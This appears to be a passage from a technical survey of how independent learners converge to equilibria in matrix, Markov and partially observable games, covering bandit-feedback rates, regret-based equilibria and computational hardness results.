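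Suppose two players guarantee a gap of t^(−a) in every round t. The table shows the consequences at T = 10⁸, omitting constants.

| Promised gap | Gap at T | Sum of squared leans | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/8) | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| t^(−1/4) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| t^(−3/8) | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |

The promise in the last row cannot be kept. The players would lean so little that the row player could not tell apart games with a shift of 0.1, so in one of them its gap would probably be about 0.05. The two columns of errors are equal at t^(−1/4), and no faster promise can be kept. After 10⁸ rounds, the gap can be about 0.0001 for the average of play, but it is about 0.01 for the strategies actually played.

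These figures describe how the error scales, not how large it is. The constant in the lower bound is 1/236, so at T = 10⁸ the bound is only about 0.00004. One of the algorithms that Fiegel and colleagues propose has a proven error of at most about 0.07 at the same T in a game with two actions per player. The lowest error that an algorithm can guarantee may be anywhere between these two values.

The exponent also depends on how the gap is measured. The rate T^(−1/4) applies to the root-mean-square gap, which gives more weight to rare large errors, and to guarantees that hold with high probability. For the expected gap the limit is T^(−1/3), or about 0.002 at T = 10⁸. The rates differ because the information the row player receives depends on the square of the column player's lean. A column player that chooses Left 51% of the time has a squared lean of 0.0001 in every round. One that mixes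 evenly in 98% of rounds and always chooses Left in the other 2% has the same average lean, but its average squared lean is fifty times as large. Rare, large deviations therefore provide more information for the same expected gap, provided that the row player knows which rounds they occur in.

The proof lets the players know the family of games and share random numbers, but it does not let play depend on the column player's past actions. This restriction does not hurt the column player, which already knows it should mix evenly.

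Some games are easier. According to Hait and colleagues, Ito and others showed in 2025 that strategies can converge at a rate of T^(−1/2), even when players cannot see each other's actions, if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses a single action in it. The constants in that bound depend on the game and can be arbitrarily large. At such an equilibrium, a player's actions do not become equally good, so the player can keep comparing them.

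### Algorithms that reach the limit

The first algorithm of Fiegel and colleagues uses separate rounds for learning and for playing well. In a few rounds, both players explore by running EXP3-IX, a standard regret-minimising algorithm. In all other rounds, each plays the average of the strategies that EXP3-IX has produced for them so far.

To reach the T^(−1/4) rate, the players explore in round t with probability t^(−1/2). By round 10⁸ they have explored about 20,000 times, so their averaged strategies have a gap of about 1/√20,000, or 0.007. The chance of exploring in that round is 1 in 10,000, so even if the gap is 1 whenever they explore, exploration adds only about 0.01 to the root-mean-square gap. Exploring with probability t^(−1/3) instead gives the T^(−1/3) rate for the expected gap.

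The players have to explore in the same rounds, because a player that explores while its opponent plays a nearly even mix learns almost nothing. To do this, they share one random number u between 0 and 1 before the game. Each player adds u to the sum of the exploration probabilities so far and explores whenever the total passes a whole number. With u = 0.3, the totals for the first four rounds are 1.3, 2.01, 2.58 and 3.08, so both explore in rounds 1, 2 and 4.

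The players exchange no messages after that, but Fiegel and colleagues concede that this is not truly uncoupled learning. They also see two other drawbacks. The exploitation rounds serve only to satisfy the guarantee, and the players still have to compute averages, which last-iterate convergence was supposed to make unnecessary.

Their second algorithm needs no averages. It penalises each player, with strength τ, for moving away from an even mix. The players approach the penalised game's single equilibrium and are about 1/(τ√T) away from it after T rounds. But this equilibrium has a gap of order τ in the original game. Setting τ = T^(−1/4) balances the two errors, making both of order T^(−1/4).

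The players therefore have to know T when they choose τ. If they plan for 10⁸ rounds, the guarantee gives no useful bound for the first 10,000 rounds and a bound of about 0.1 after a million, whereas the t^(−1/4) rate would give 0.03. Fiegel and colleagues avoid this problem by restarting with longer and longer planned runs and phasing in each new run gradually. However, the players then need a shared random number again so that they switch between runs in the same rounds.

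Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, remove the need for both a shared draw and a planned end. Each player follows the same kind of penalised update. The gap shrinks as t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, and this bound holds for all rounds simultaneously with high probability. Their approach extends to games with several moves and hidden information.

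The improvement comes partly from the log-barrier penalty, the negative sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, which keeps the player's policy changing smoothly even when its loss estimates are very large. Suppose a player tries an action that it uses with probability 0.001 and incurs a loss of 1. The usual estimate divides the loss by that probability, which gives 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.01, EXP3 multiplies the action's probability by e^(−10), which practically eliminates the action after one round. With the log-barrier, the same round lowers the probability from 0.001 to about 0.00099.

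### Turning averages into play

Researchers were already proving faster convergence rates before the lower bound was known. In 2023, Yang Cai, Haipeng Luo, Chen-Yu Wei and Weiqiang Zheng used mirror descent to prove the first rates for this problem, T^(−1/8) with high probability and T^(−1/6) in expectation.

In 2025, the same four researchers took a different approach, building on the known result that the average of play converges quickly. In their reduction, each player runs a learning algorithm privately but plays the running average of the strategies it suggests. The algorithm needs to know how the player's actions would have done against the opponent's latest private strategy, but the opponent plays only the average. The player can work this out because payoffs are linear. For example, if an action earned 0.4 against the opponent's first strategy and 0.5 against the average of the first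 two, it would have earned 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 against the second.

When players know the exact payoff of every action, the strategies they actually play converge at a rate of 1/T, as fast as the average. With bandit feedback, they have only estimates of the payoffs, and the subtraction magnifies the errors. At the hundredth step, the subtraction multiplies the average by 100, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 1.

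Cai and colleagues therefore have players repeat the t-th strategy for about t⁴ rounds, with some forced exploration, before they update. The gap after t updates is about 1/t, but those updates take about t⁵/5 rounds, so the gap shrinks as T^(−1/5) over T rounds. In 10⁸ rounds, the players update only about 55 times.

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the reduction to players who choose from a continuous convex set, such as a range of prices for several goods. Each player sees the exact payoff of its chosen point against its opponent's. In a matrix game, this would mean seeing the expected payoff of two mixed strategies, not the result of one draw from each.

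That makes exploration much more efficient. Suppose a player earns 0.5 at its current point and 0.503 after moving 1% of the way towards another. The other point would then earn (0.503 − 0.99 × 0.5)/0.01 = 0.8. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies any error a hundredfold, but the opponent's experiments cause correspondingly small errors if they are just as small. Each step therefore needs about t³ rounds instead of t⁴, which produces the T^(−1/4) rate mentioned earlier. Maiti and colleagues warn against comparing this rate directly with those for matrix games, because the feedback is different.

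A method whose error bound shrinks faster can still have the worse guarantee for many rounds. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, shows how the bounds depend on the number of actions d. The 2025 reduction has an error of order d^(1/5)·t^(−1/5), and the log-barrier method has one of order d²·t^(−1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second bound becomes smaller only after d³⁶ rounds, which is about 70 billion for two actions. Fiegel and colleagues did not optimise their constants and expect their method to do better in practice than in theory.

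### What players gain by seeing the actions

Fiegel and colleagues note that their lower bound no longer holds if players see each other's actions, because the row player can then estimate the matrix entry by entry. Each play of the top row gives information about ε itself, however slightly the column player favors one action over another. The error in each estimate shrinks as T^(−1/2), as long as both players use every action often enough.

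That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Hait and colleagues illustrate the problem with this game, in which the entries are the row player's losses and ε is small and unknown:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

The pair of row 3 and column 3 has a gap of 2ε, so the players need to learn ε to know how good that pair is. But ε appears only where row 2 meets column 3 and where row 3 meets column 2, and both pairs have a gap of more than 1. A player that stops using actions once they look bad would never learn ε. This cannot happen in a single-player problem, because trying an action reveals how good it is.

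Mixing in some uniform exploration also falls short, since Hait and colleagues prove only a T^(−1/4) guarantee for it, no better than the rate without visible actions. Their algorithm works in stages that double in length. At the start of each stage, both players estimate the payoff matrix from the previous stage, add a log-barrier penalty for each player, and compute the equilibrium of the resulting game. They play that equilibrium until the stage ends. Both have seen the same actions and payoffs, so they arrive at the same estimates without communicating. The penalty keeps every action in use, but the worse an action looks, the less often it is played.

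The gap shrinks as d²·t^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, in every round with high probability. In tests on two simulated security games with 21 to 61 actions per player, the algorithm had a smaller gap over ten million rounds than uniform exploration or any of four algorithms that ignore the opponent's actions, including log-barrier and reduction methods.

Zhang improves the error to √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible dependence on d and t, because a game whose columns are all the same is a single-player problem with d actions. Reaching a gap of 0.01 with ten actions takes about 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

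| Method | Opponent's actions | Gap after T rounds | At T = 10⁸, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, 2023 | Hidden | T^(−1/8) | 0.1 |
| Cai and colleagues, reduction | Hidden | T^(−1/5) | 0.025 |
| Fiegel and colleagues, log-barrier | Hidden | T^(−1/4) | 0.01 |
| Hait and colleagues | Visible | T^(−1/2) | 0.0001 |

Hidden actions also lower a player's payoff while it learns, whatever its opponent does. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game, which in game G is a 50% chance of losing. While the row player's estimates are inaccurate, an opponent can make it lose more often, for example by switching to Right. Nash regret here means the player's total shortfall from the value of the game, whereas for potential games it meant the largest gain from deviating.

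*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) compares learners that can and cannot see the opponent's actions. A learner that cannot see them has Nash regret of at least order √T after T rounds for some game in a fixed family of 2-by-2 games. If the learner can see them, Zhang's algorithm keeps the regret to order (log T)² in any fixed game. At T = 10⁸, √T is 10,000 and (log T)² is about 340, but the (log T)² bound also has a constant that depends on the game and may be large.

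The algorithm stays near its estimated equilibrium and shifts slightly in response to each action it sees. An opponent who exploits an estimation error has to favour some columns, and the learner can recover its losses by adjusting to them. Seeing the actions is again unnecessary in the easiest games, where each player has one equilibrium action that is strictly better than its alternatives. In these games, a learner can keep its regret to the order of log T using only its own payoffs.

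### Zero-sum games with states

In a Markov game, the payoff of an action also depends on what happens in later states, where the opponent is still learning. The 2023 mirror descent work includes a version for Markov games. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), each player instead estimates the value of its own actions from its payoffs and gradually moves its policy towards a smoothed best response, which favours the action that looks best but still uses the others. Meanwhile, the players update their estimates of each state's value.

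Both players follow the same rule, whereas the method of Daskalakis and colleagues requires one player to agree to learn more slowly. Chen and colleagues prove that, "up to a smoothing bias", about 1/ε² samples are enough for an error of ε in Markov games, and about 1/ε in matrix games.

Because of this bias, the fast rate describes convergence to a smoothed version of the equilibrium. Less smoothing brings that version closer to the real equilibrium but slows learning. The fast rate of 1/ε rounds cannot hold for the true gap in matrix games, because the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues implies that the number of rounds needed to bring that gap down to ε grows at least as 1/ε³. Cai and colleagues give a rate of T^(−1/8) in expectation for the true gap under these best-response methods, which means about 1/ε⁸ rounds. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic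 Games* (2024), by the same group as the 2023 paper, develops the approach further for games without a fixed end and again gives guarantees for the last iterate.

Another option is to allow policies that depend on the history of play, not only on the current state. Daskalakis and colleagues note that Nash V-learning, which produces such policies, also works from a player's own record and needs far fewer episodes than their gradient method. Cai and colleagues still listed faster last-iterate rates for Markov games with bandit feedback among the open problems in their 2025 paper.

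## What can independent learners reach when interests are mixed?

Most games are neither zero-sum nor potential games, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. If such a game has a single state, players who see only their own payoffs can still quickly reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Reaching even this weaker equilibrium is much harder when the game has more than one state.

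### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose the players play T rounds of a matrix game, aᵗ is the joint action in round t, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The player's average regret for not having played some action b throughout is

(1/T) Σₜ [ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵗ) ]

Suppose a referee draws one of the T rounds at random and tells each player to repeat its action from that round. The second terms average to player i's expected payoff if it obeys, and the first terms average to its expected payoff if it always plays b. If no player's regret exceeds ε for any action, no player can expect to gain more than ε by ignoring the referee. The distribution of the referee's instructions is therefore an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

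A bandit algorithm such as EXP3-IX keeps a player's average regret after T rounds to the order of √(A/T), where A is the number of the player's own actions. This bound holds whatever the other players do and however many there are. With ten actions, reducing average regret to 0.05 takes about 4,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can still include plainly bad play. Suppose two players share one payoff. Player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 1 chooses A, B or D:

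| Shared payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Player 1 always gets 0.1 less from D than from A. If a referee calls "D, Left" half the time and "B, Right" the other half, and both players follow the calls, each gets 0.95 on average. Player 1 would get only 0.5 by committing to A. Neither player gains by ignoring the referee and committing to one action, even though player 1 would do better to play A whenever the referee calls D.

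Swap regret measures this mistake by how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, which here is 0.05 per round. If all players have low swap regret, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a stricter concept that rules out actions like D.

### Why smooth uncoupled rules miss Nash equilibria

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that a class of uncoupled rules cannot always lead to a Nash equilibrium. In their continuous-time setting, each player's mixed strategy changes at a rate that is a smooth function of everyone's current mixed strategies and the player's own payoffs, so the rules have no randomness or memory. A rule succeeds if, in every game with a unique Nash equilibrium, play stays at the equilibrium once there and returns to it exponentially fast after small deviations. No rule in the class succeeds, even if it only has to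 work for games close to one particular three-player game.

In a three-player game, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns 1 if it shows heads and the player it wants to differ from shows tails, and sᵢ if the sides are reversed, where sᵢ is close to 1. Player 1 is indifferent between its actions only if player 2 shows heads with probability 1/(1 + s₁). So player 1's payoffs determine player 2's equilibrium strategy, player 2's payoffs determine player 3's, and player 3's payoffs determine player 1's.

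Player 1's rule cannot depend on s₂ or s₃. But as those two numbers vary, the equilibrium strategies of players 3 and 1 vary too, and player 1 has to be at rest at every one of these equilibria. Near the equilibrium, its rate of change can therefore respond only to player 2's deviation, and the same reasoning applies around the circle:

dx₁/dt = c₁x₂, dx₂/dt = c₂x₃, dx₃/dt = c₃x₁

Each x is a player's deviation from equilibrium, and each c is a constant set by that player's rule. If deviations change as e^(λt), then λ must satisfy λ³ = c₁c₂c₃. The three solutions add up to zero. Unless all three are zero, at least one has a positive real part, and the corresponding deviations grow. If all three are zero, the players do not return to equilibrium exponentially.

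Hidden actions do not cause the failure, because these players can see one another's mixed strategies. Even gradient learners still converge to a strict equilibrium if they start close enough to it.

### Trial and error

Foster and Young's telephone rule from 2006 falls outside the theorem because it is random, keeps a record of the day's payoffs, and jumps between mixed strategies. Players only have to find an equilibrium by chance and then stop searching, so the equilibrium doesn't have to attract them. Foster and Young prove that in any finite two-player game, such rules can keep play as close to a Nash equilibrium, and for as large a share of the time, as desired.

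This random search for an equilibrium is slow. Suppose two players play matching pennies. Each keeps a mixed strategy for a period, then draws a new one at random if another action would have earned over 0.05 more per round on average. Both players keep their strategies only if each plays heads with a probability within about 0.05 of one half, which is true of about one random pair of strategies in a hundred. Only dissatisfied players draw again, and finding a good pair takes about 120 periods on average if nobody misjudges the payoffs. To bring the typical error in an action's average payoff down to 0.02, a player needs to try each action about 600 times. If players try a random action in 5% of rounds, a period has to last 24,000 rounds and the search takes nearly three million.

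Finding a mixed equilibrium by random draws gets much harder as the number of actions grows. If two players each have ten actions, an equilibrium that uses all of them fixes nine probabilities per player, or 18 in total. If a random draw independently gets each probability close enough a tenth of the time, it gets all 18 close enough about once in 10¹⁸ draws.

Later rules of this kind also try to find a good outcome. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) describes two sets of payoff-based rules. Those of Marden and colleagues (2014) favour outcomes for which no alternative is better for everybody, and those of Pradelski and Young (2012) select among equilibria in the same way. The selected outcomes are guaranteed to be stochastically stable, which means that play spends nearly all its time at them as experiments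 become rare.

When players rarely experiment, they can also take a long time to find a better outcome. The two firms described earlier choose between an old standard paying 3 and a new one paying 4 if both adopt it. If both use the old standard, a firm that tries the new one alone earns 0, so they earn 4 only if both try it in the same round. If each tries it 1% of the time, this happens about once in 10,000 rounds. At 0.1%, it happens about once in a million.

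### Games with states

A Markov game is also a matrix game in which each "action" is a whole policy, so the regret argument still applies in principle. But the number of policies is enormous, and a bandit algorithm would have to try each one. With two states, two actions and ten steps, a player that remembers its own history can face 699,050 different situations, which gives it 2^699,050 deterministic policies.

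*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can give every player low regret when all of them use it, assuming PPAD ≠ P. (This is Dylan Foster, not the Dean Foster of Foster and Young.) PPAD is a class of computational problems whose hardest members include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves these hardest problems.

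The first theorem covers two players using Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and step. If PPAD ≠ P, no polynomial-time algorithm can take the description of a two-player game and produce a sequence of these policies under which both players' average regret vanishes. More exactly, for a game of size N and any constant C above 4, no such algorithm can produce N^C joint policies under which both players' average regret is at most N^(−1/C). The second theorem allows policies that depend on history, but it requires three players and the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD problems in polynomial time either.

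Regret here compares a player's return with that of the best policy in hindsight, including policies that react to what happens during an episode. Foster and colleagues use a two-step game to show how much including these policies matters. Player 2 picks action 1 or 2 at random and repeats it in the second step. Player 1 earns 1/2 in the first step if player 2 picked action 1, and 1/2 in the second step if the two actions match. Every Markov policy earns player 1 an average of 1/2. But the first reward reveals player 2's choice, so if player 1 remembers that reward, it can always match in the second step and earn 3/4 on average.

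### How a short list of policies gives away a Nash equilibrium

As in a matrix game, low regret over T episodes lets a referee produce an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium by drawing one of the T joint policies. Foster and colleagues call such an equilibrium sparse because it mixes only T policies, in each of which the players randomise independently. They show that a fast algorithm for computing sparse equilibria could also be used to compute a Nash equilibrium of any two-player matrix game quickly.

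A matrix game can be turned into a Markov game in which the players repeat it many times per episode and the state records the actions both players took in the previous step. In a sparse equilibrium of this Markov game, a referee draws one of T policies for the players to follow. A player that considers deviating does not know which policy was drawn, but it can watch the opponent's moves, give more weight to the policies that predicted them well, and play its best reply to the weighted prediction.

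These predictions soon become accurate. Their total expected error over the whole episode, measured in nats, is at most ln T, where T is the number of policies. With a million policies, ln T is 13.8, so in an episode of 1,000 steps the predicted probabilities are off by at most about 0.08 on average. The player therefore comes close to its best reply in most steps. Since no deviation gains much in an equilibrium, there must be some step in which both players are already playing approximate best replies to each other. Their strategies in that step form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game, which can be found by testing every combination of step, state and policy.

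Lengthening the list doesn't help much, because doubling it adds only 0.7 to ln T. To keep the player uncertain throughout the episode, the number of policies has to grow exponentially with the episode's length.

If policies can react to history, the opponent may punish a player who deviates, as in tit-for-tat. Foster and colleagues prevent this by adding a third player, a "kibitzer", who advises one of the others to switch to a particular action. The kibitzer's payoff is whatever that player would have gained by switching, and the player loses the same amount. The others cannot punish the kibitzer, because some piece of advice always gives it a payoff of at least zero, whatever they do. It is still open whether the result holds for two players with history-dependent policies. A fast algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium does exist for infinitely repeated two-player matrix games.

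These results do not depend on hidden actions. They also apply to a central controller that knows all the rules and chooses every player's policies, as long as it must produce a sequence in which the players randomise independently. In the two-player construction, the players can see each other's actions because the state records them.

A third theorem, which needs no assumption about PPAD, covers algorithms that start without knowing the game and learn by querying one state and joint action at a time. Each query reveals every player's rewards and the exact probabilities of the next state. For some games with m + 1 players, such an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in m to reach low regret, unless its sequence of policies is exponentially long. The numbers of states, steps and actions per player in these games grow only polynomially with m.

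This proof builds on earlier results showing that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many queries in some m-player matrix games. A round of play gives no more information than one query, so trial-and-error methods also need exponentially many rounds in those games.

### V-learning and its shared random numbers

Players can still learn a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently if they can share random numbers after learning. In V-learning, which several groups developed in 2021, each player first updates its policies from its own record, with no shared randomness. The players then turn their records into a joint policy. They start from a random past episode. At each state they reach, they draw one of the visits to that state made before the current episode and switch to the policies of the episode that visit came from, which becomes the current episode. The players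 must share random numbers so that their draws match, but they exchange nothing else.

To reach an error of ε, V-learning needs a number of episodes that is proportional to 1/ε² and polynomial in the number of states, the number of steps and the largest number of actions any player has. The hardness results do not apply to V-learning because its output is not sparse. Foster and colleagues show that after K episodes of H steps in a game with S states, the output can mix as many as K^(KHS+1) policies, which is 10^150,003 for 1,000 episodes, ten steps and five states.

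The hardness results apply to the first phase. V-learning runs in polynomial time and its players use Markov policies while they learn, so if PPAD ≠ P, that phase cannot guarantee low regret. The players can still achieve low regret overall if they share random numbers while playing. Over a million episodes, they could learn for the first 10,000 and follow the output together for the rest. Each player's total regret then grows as T^(2/3).

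### Comparing only with Markov policies

Another way to avoid the hardness results is to weaken the definition of regret by comparing a player only with Markov policies. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) does this, and gives an algorithm that keeps every player's swap regret low without communication if all players use it.

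The algorithm runs a separate regret minimiser in each state. This is difficult because a mistake in a state matters in proportion to how often the comparison policy would have visited that state, and the player never sees these weights. The weights also change over time because they depend on the other players' policies. An algorithm that treats all past rounds alike can fail even if the weights change by only a constant amount in total.

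Erez and colleagues solve this by making all players' policies change slowly. They prove that the sum of the squared policy changes over T episodes is only of order log T, so the sum of the changes is of order √(T log T). Ignoring other factors, that is about 3,700 over a million episodes, or 0.004 per episode. The weights therefore drift slowly enough for mirror descent to track them.

If players receive exact action values, average swap regret shrinks as T^(−1/4). If they see only their own losses, they hold their policies fixed for blocks of episodes to estimate those values, and the rate slows to T^(−1/9), so halving the regret takes 512 times as many episodes. The slower rate also assumes that every state has some minimum chance of occurring whatever the players do. If players have exact values and cannot affect one another's states, as with the households and their batteries, the rate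 improves to about 1/T.

However, a player with no regret by this measure may still do badly. In the two-step game of Foster and colleagues, player 1 has zero regret against Markov policies but earns 1/2 instead of 3/4.

### Discounted games

Yorulmaz and colleagues keep the stricter definition of regret and accept a slower algorithm. They use a version of mirror descent in which players learn slowly in the early steps of an episode and quickly in the later ones. Policies in early steps determine which histories come up later, so if those policies barely change, the learning problem in later steps stays nearly constant. With three steps per episode and a million episodes, the learning rates for the first, second and third steps are proportional to about 0.00006, 0.004 and 0.25.

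After T episodes, the average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of order T^(−3/(3H+1)), where H is the number of steps. Long episodes make this rate very slow:

| Steps per episode | Error | Extra episodes needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−3/4) | 2.5 times |
| 3 | T^(−3/10) | 10 times |
| 10 | T^(−3/31) | about 1,300 times |
| 20 | T^(−3/61) | about 1.3 million times |

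Discounting helps because rewards far in the future hardly count. The players can therefore learn only the first L steps and play at random afterwards, where L grows in proportion to log(1/ε). For any fixed discount factor, the number of episodes is then quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, so it grows faster than any power of 1/ε but slower than an exponential. A version for players who see only their own trajectories has a similar guarantee if every state comes up often enough. Yorulmaz and colleagues say that theirs appears to be the first radically uncoupled algorithm with a sub-exponential guarantee that holds without restricting the structure of the game.

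The guarantee requires too many episodes to be of much practical use. With γ = 0.5 and an error of 0.1, six steps are enough, but the bound is about 170 million episodes even without its large constant. With γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives 51 steps and about 10⁶⁷ episodes. The algorithm did better in tests on four small games, where the error fell steadily over 500,000 episodes as each player learned only from its own trajectory.

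Yorulmaz and colleagues also argue that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same job, for any fixed discount factor, if the error has to shrink polynomially with the size of the game. Their proof assumes "ETH for PPAD", which says that a problem called EndOfALine takes exponential time. In this problem, two circuits describe a huge collection of chains, and the task is to find a chain end other than the one given. Assuming only PPAD ≠ P is not enough, because only a logarithmic number of steps matter in a discounted game, so the proof recovers a hidden Nash equilibrium only roughly, with an error that stays constant as the game grows.

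The assumption is stronger than the better-known Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. A computer can check a proposed answer to EndOfALine by running the circuits, and a standard translation turns that check into a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the size of the circuits. Any algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time can therefore solve EndOfALine in less than exponential time, so ETH for PPAD can hold only if ETH does. ETH was refuted in October 2026, after the paper appeared. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's refutation, which came with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). ETH for PPAD, as Yorulmaz and colleagues state it, is therefore also false.

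This leaves their lower bound without a proof, but does not show that it is false. The argument needs only that rough Nash equilibria take more than polynomial time to compute, which a weaker assumption about EndOfALine could still imply. Foster and colleagues' main theorems do not depend on ETH for PPAD, although an extension to constant errors does.

### Markets with unseen rivals

Independent learners can reach a Nash equilibrium in some games with mixed interests and a changing state. Chu and colleagues prove this for linear-quadratic games, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and all players' actions, and costs are quadratic. In their market example, each firm fits the price equation as if it had no rivals, computes the best output rule for that equation, and adds some random variation to its output. It keeps the rule fixed for a period, refits the equation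 using only data from that period, and then repeats the process over a longer period.

The fitted equation includes the rivals' behaviour, so each update is a noisy best reply to the rivals' latest rules. The main condition for convergence is that each round of best replies reduces the firms' distance from equilibrium to at most ζ times its previous value, for some fixed ζ below 1.

A market without states shows when this holds. If the price is 10 minus total output and production costs nothing, a firm's best reply is half the difference between 10 and its rivals' total output. Two firms that start at 3 move to 3.5, then 3.25, then 3.375, and the distance to the equilibrium of 3.33 halves each time. Three firms that start at 3 alternate between 2 and 3 forever. Four firms jump from 3 to 0.5 to 4.25 and never converge.

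If best replies converge, the firms' rules approach the Nash equilibrium at a rate of up to about t^(−1/4) after t time steps. A single learner gets the same rate with its best exploration schedule, so unseen rivals do not slow the rate in stable markets. In less stable markets, the number of updates limits the rate. If each period is twice as long as the last and each best reply removes only 10% of the error, the rate drops to about t^(−0.15). In simulations with two firms, the measured exponents were between 0.25 and 0.27.

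In a slow-moving market, firms came within 1% of their equilibrium rules about six times faster when a regulator published total output. Firms that could not see total output earned less than their equilibrium profits while they were learning. In markets that violated the stability condition, output rules sometimes oscillated indefinitely.

### One bit per round

Kiremitci and colleagues let each player broadcast one bit, "content" or "discontent", to the others after trying a policy. Each player sees the state and its own rewards. It can signal content only if switching policies would not raise its payoff by more than a set tolerance. Even then, it does so at random, with a probability that rises with its payoff. If all players signal content, their joint policy must be an approximate equilibrium, and this happens more often at equilibria with a higher total payoff.

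Suppose each of the two firms choosing a technical standard signals that it is content with probability 0.5^(4 − payoff) when it has no reason to switch, and never otherwise. If both use the new standard, each earns 4 and always signals content. If both use the old one, each earns 3 and signals content half the time, so both do so a quarter of the time. If they use different standards, at least one wants to switch, so they never both signal content. When the firms try all combinations equally often, both use the new standard in 80% of the rounds in which both signal content. Independent gradient learners that start from an even mix end up with the old standard.

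In the simplest version, the players explore for a while and then commit to the joint policy that most often made everybody content. Kiremitci and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the expected shortfall in total payoff relative to the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time. The tolerances must be large enough for a deterministic equilibrium to exist. In matching pennies, that would require a tolerance as large as the whole stake.

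The method still requires a large search because the players explore by trying joint policies at random. With five states and two actions, each player has 32 deterministic policies. Two players have 1,024 combinations to try, and ten players have about 10¹⁵.

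## Can independent learners converge when the state is hidden too?

Independent learners can converge when the state is hidden, but the known guarantees cover only special games. In some, each player controls its own hidden state and the rewards come from a potential function. In others, two players have opposed interests and neither forgets anything. Outside these games, the known efficient methods need the players to share information.

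### What a hidden state changes

A player can still estimate its own gradient when the state is hidden. Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar (2018) show this for a single learner in *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*. The probability of an episode now also includes the probability of each observation, but that factor does not depend on the player's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient just as the opponent's policy does. They also point out that a policy with limited memory is equivalent to a memoryless policy that takes the whole remembered window as its observation.

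The harder task is working out the state. A player's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible state, given everything it has observed and done. That belief depends on what the other players do. Suppose two technicians look after a machine that was broken last night, and one technician's sensor, which is right 80% of the time, now reads "working". If the colleague repairs a broken machine overnight half the time, the machine works with probability 0.8. If the colleague does so one night in ten, the probability is 0.31. A technician who cannot see the colleague's actions does not know which probability is right, and the right one changes as the colleague learns.

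Players can also hold contradictory beliefs. In the tiger problem, if one player hears the tiger on the left and the other hears it on the right, each is 85% sure that the tiger is on the side where they heard it, and neither knows that they disagree.

### How hard the general problem is

When the state is hidden, the problem is hard even for a single player who knows all the rules. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy in this setting is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. According to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022), later work extended this result to finding a policy within a constant error of the best. Using only the latest observation does not help, because finding the best such policy is NP-hard, and that policy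 may be far worse than one with memory.

When several players share one reward but see different things, finding their best joint policy is NEXP-hard, as Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption, because some problems in NEXP provably take exponential time. Equilibria can be hard to find too. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, prove that even approximate coarse correlated equilibria are PSPACE-hard to compute in zero-sum and shared-reward games, unless both the observations are informative and the players share information. Independent learners cannot avoid these limits, because a computer that knew the rules could simulate them.

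Golowich and colleagues make "informative" precise with a condition called γ-observability. If two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least γ times that amount. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. They prove that under this condition, the expected error from a wrong initial belief is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ·S after t steps, where S is the number of states. With γ = 1/2 and ten states, the bound falls below 0.1 after 72 steps. A player can therefore plan in quasi-polynomial time using a limited window of recent history.

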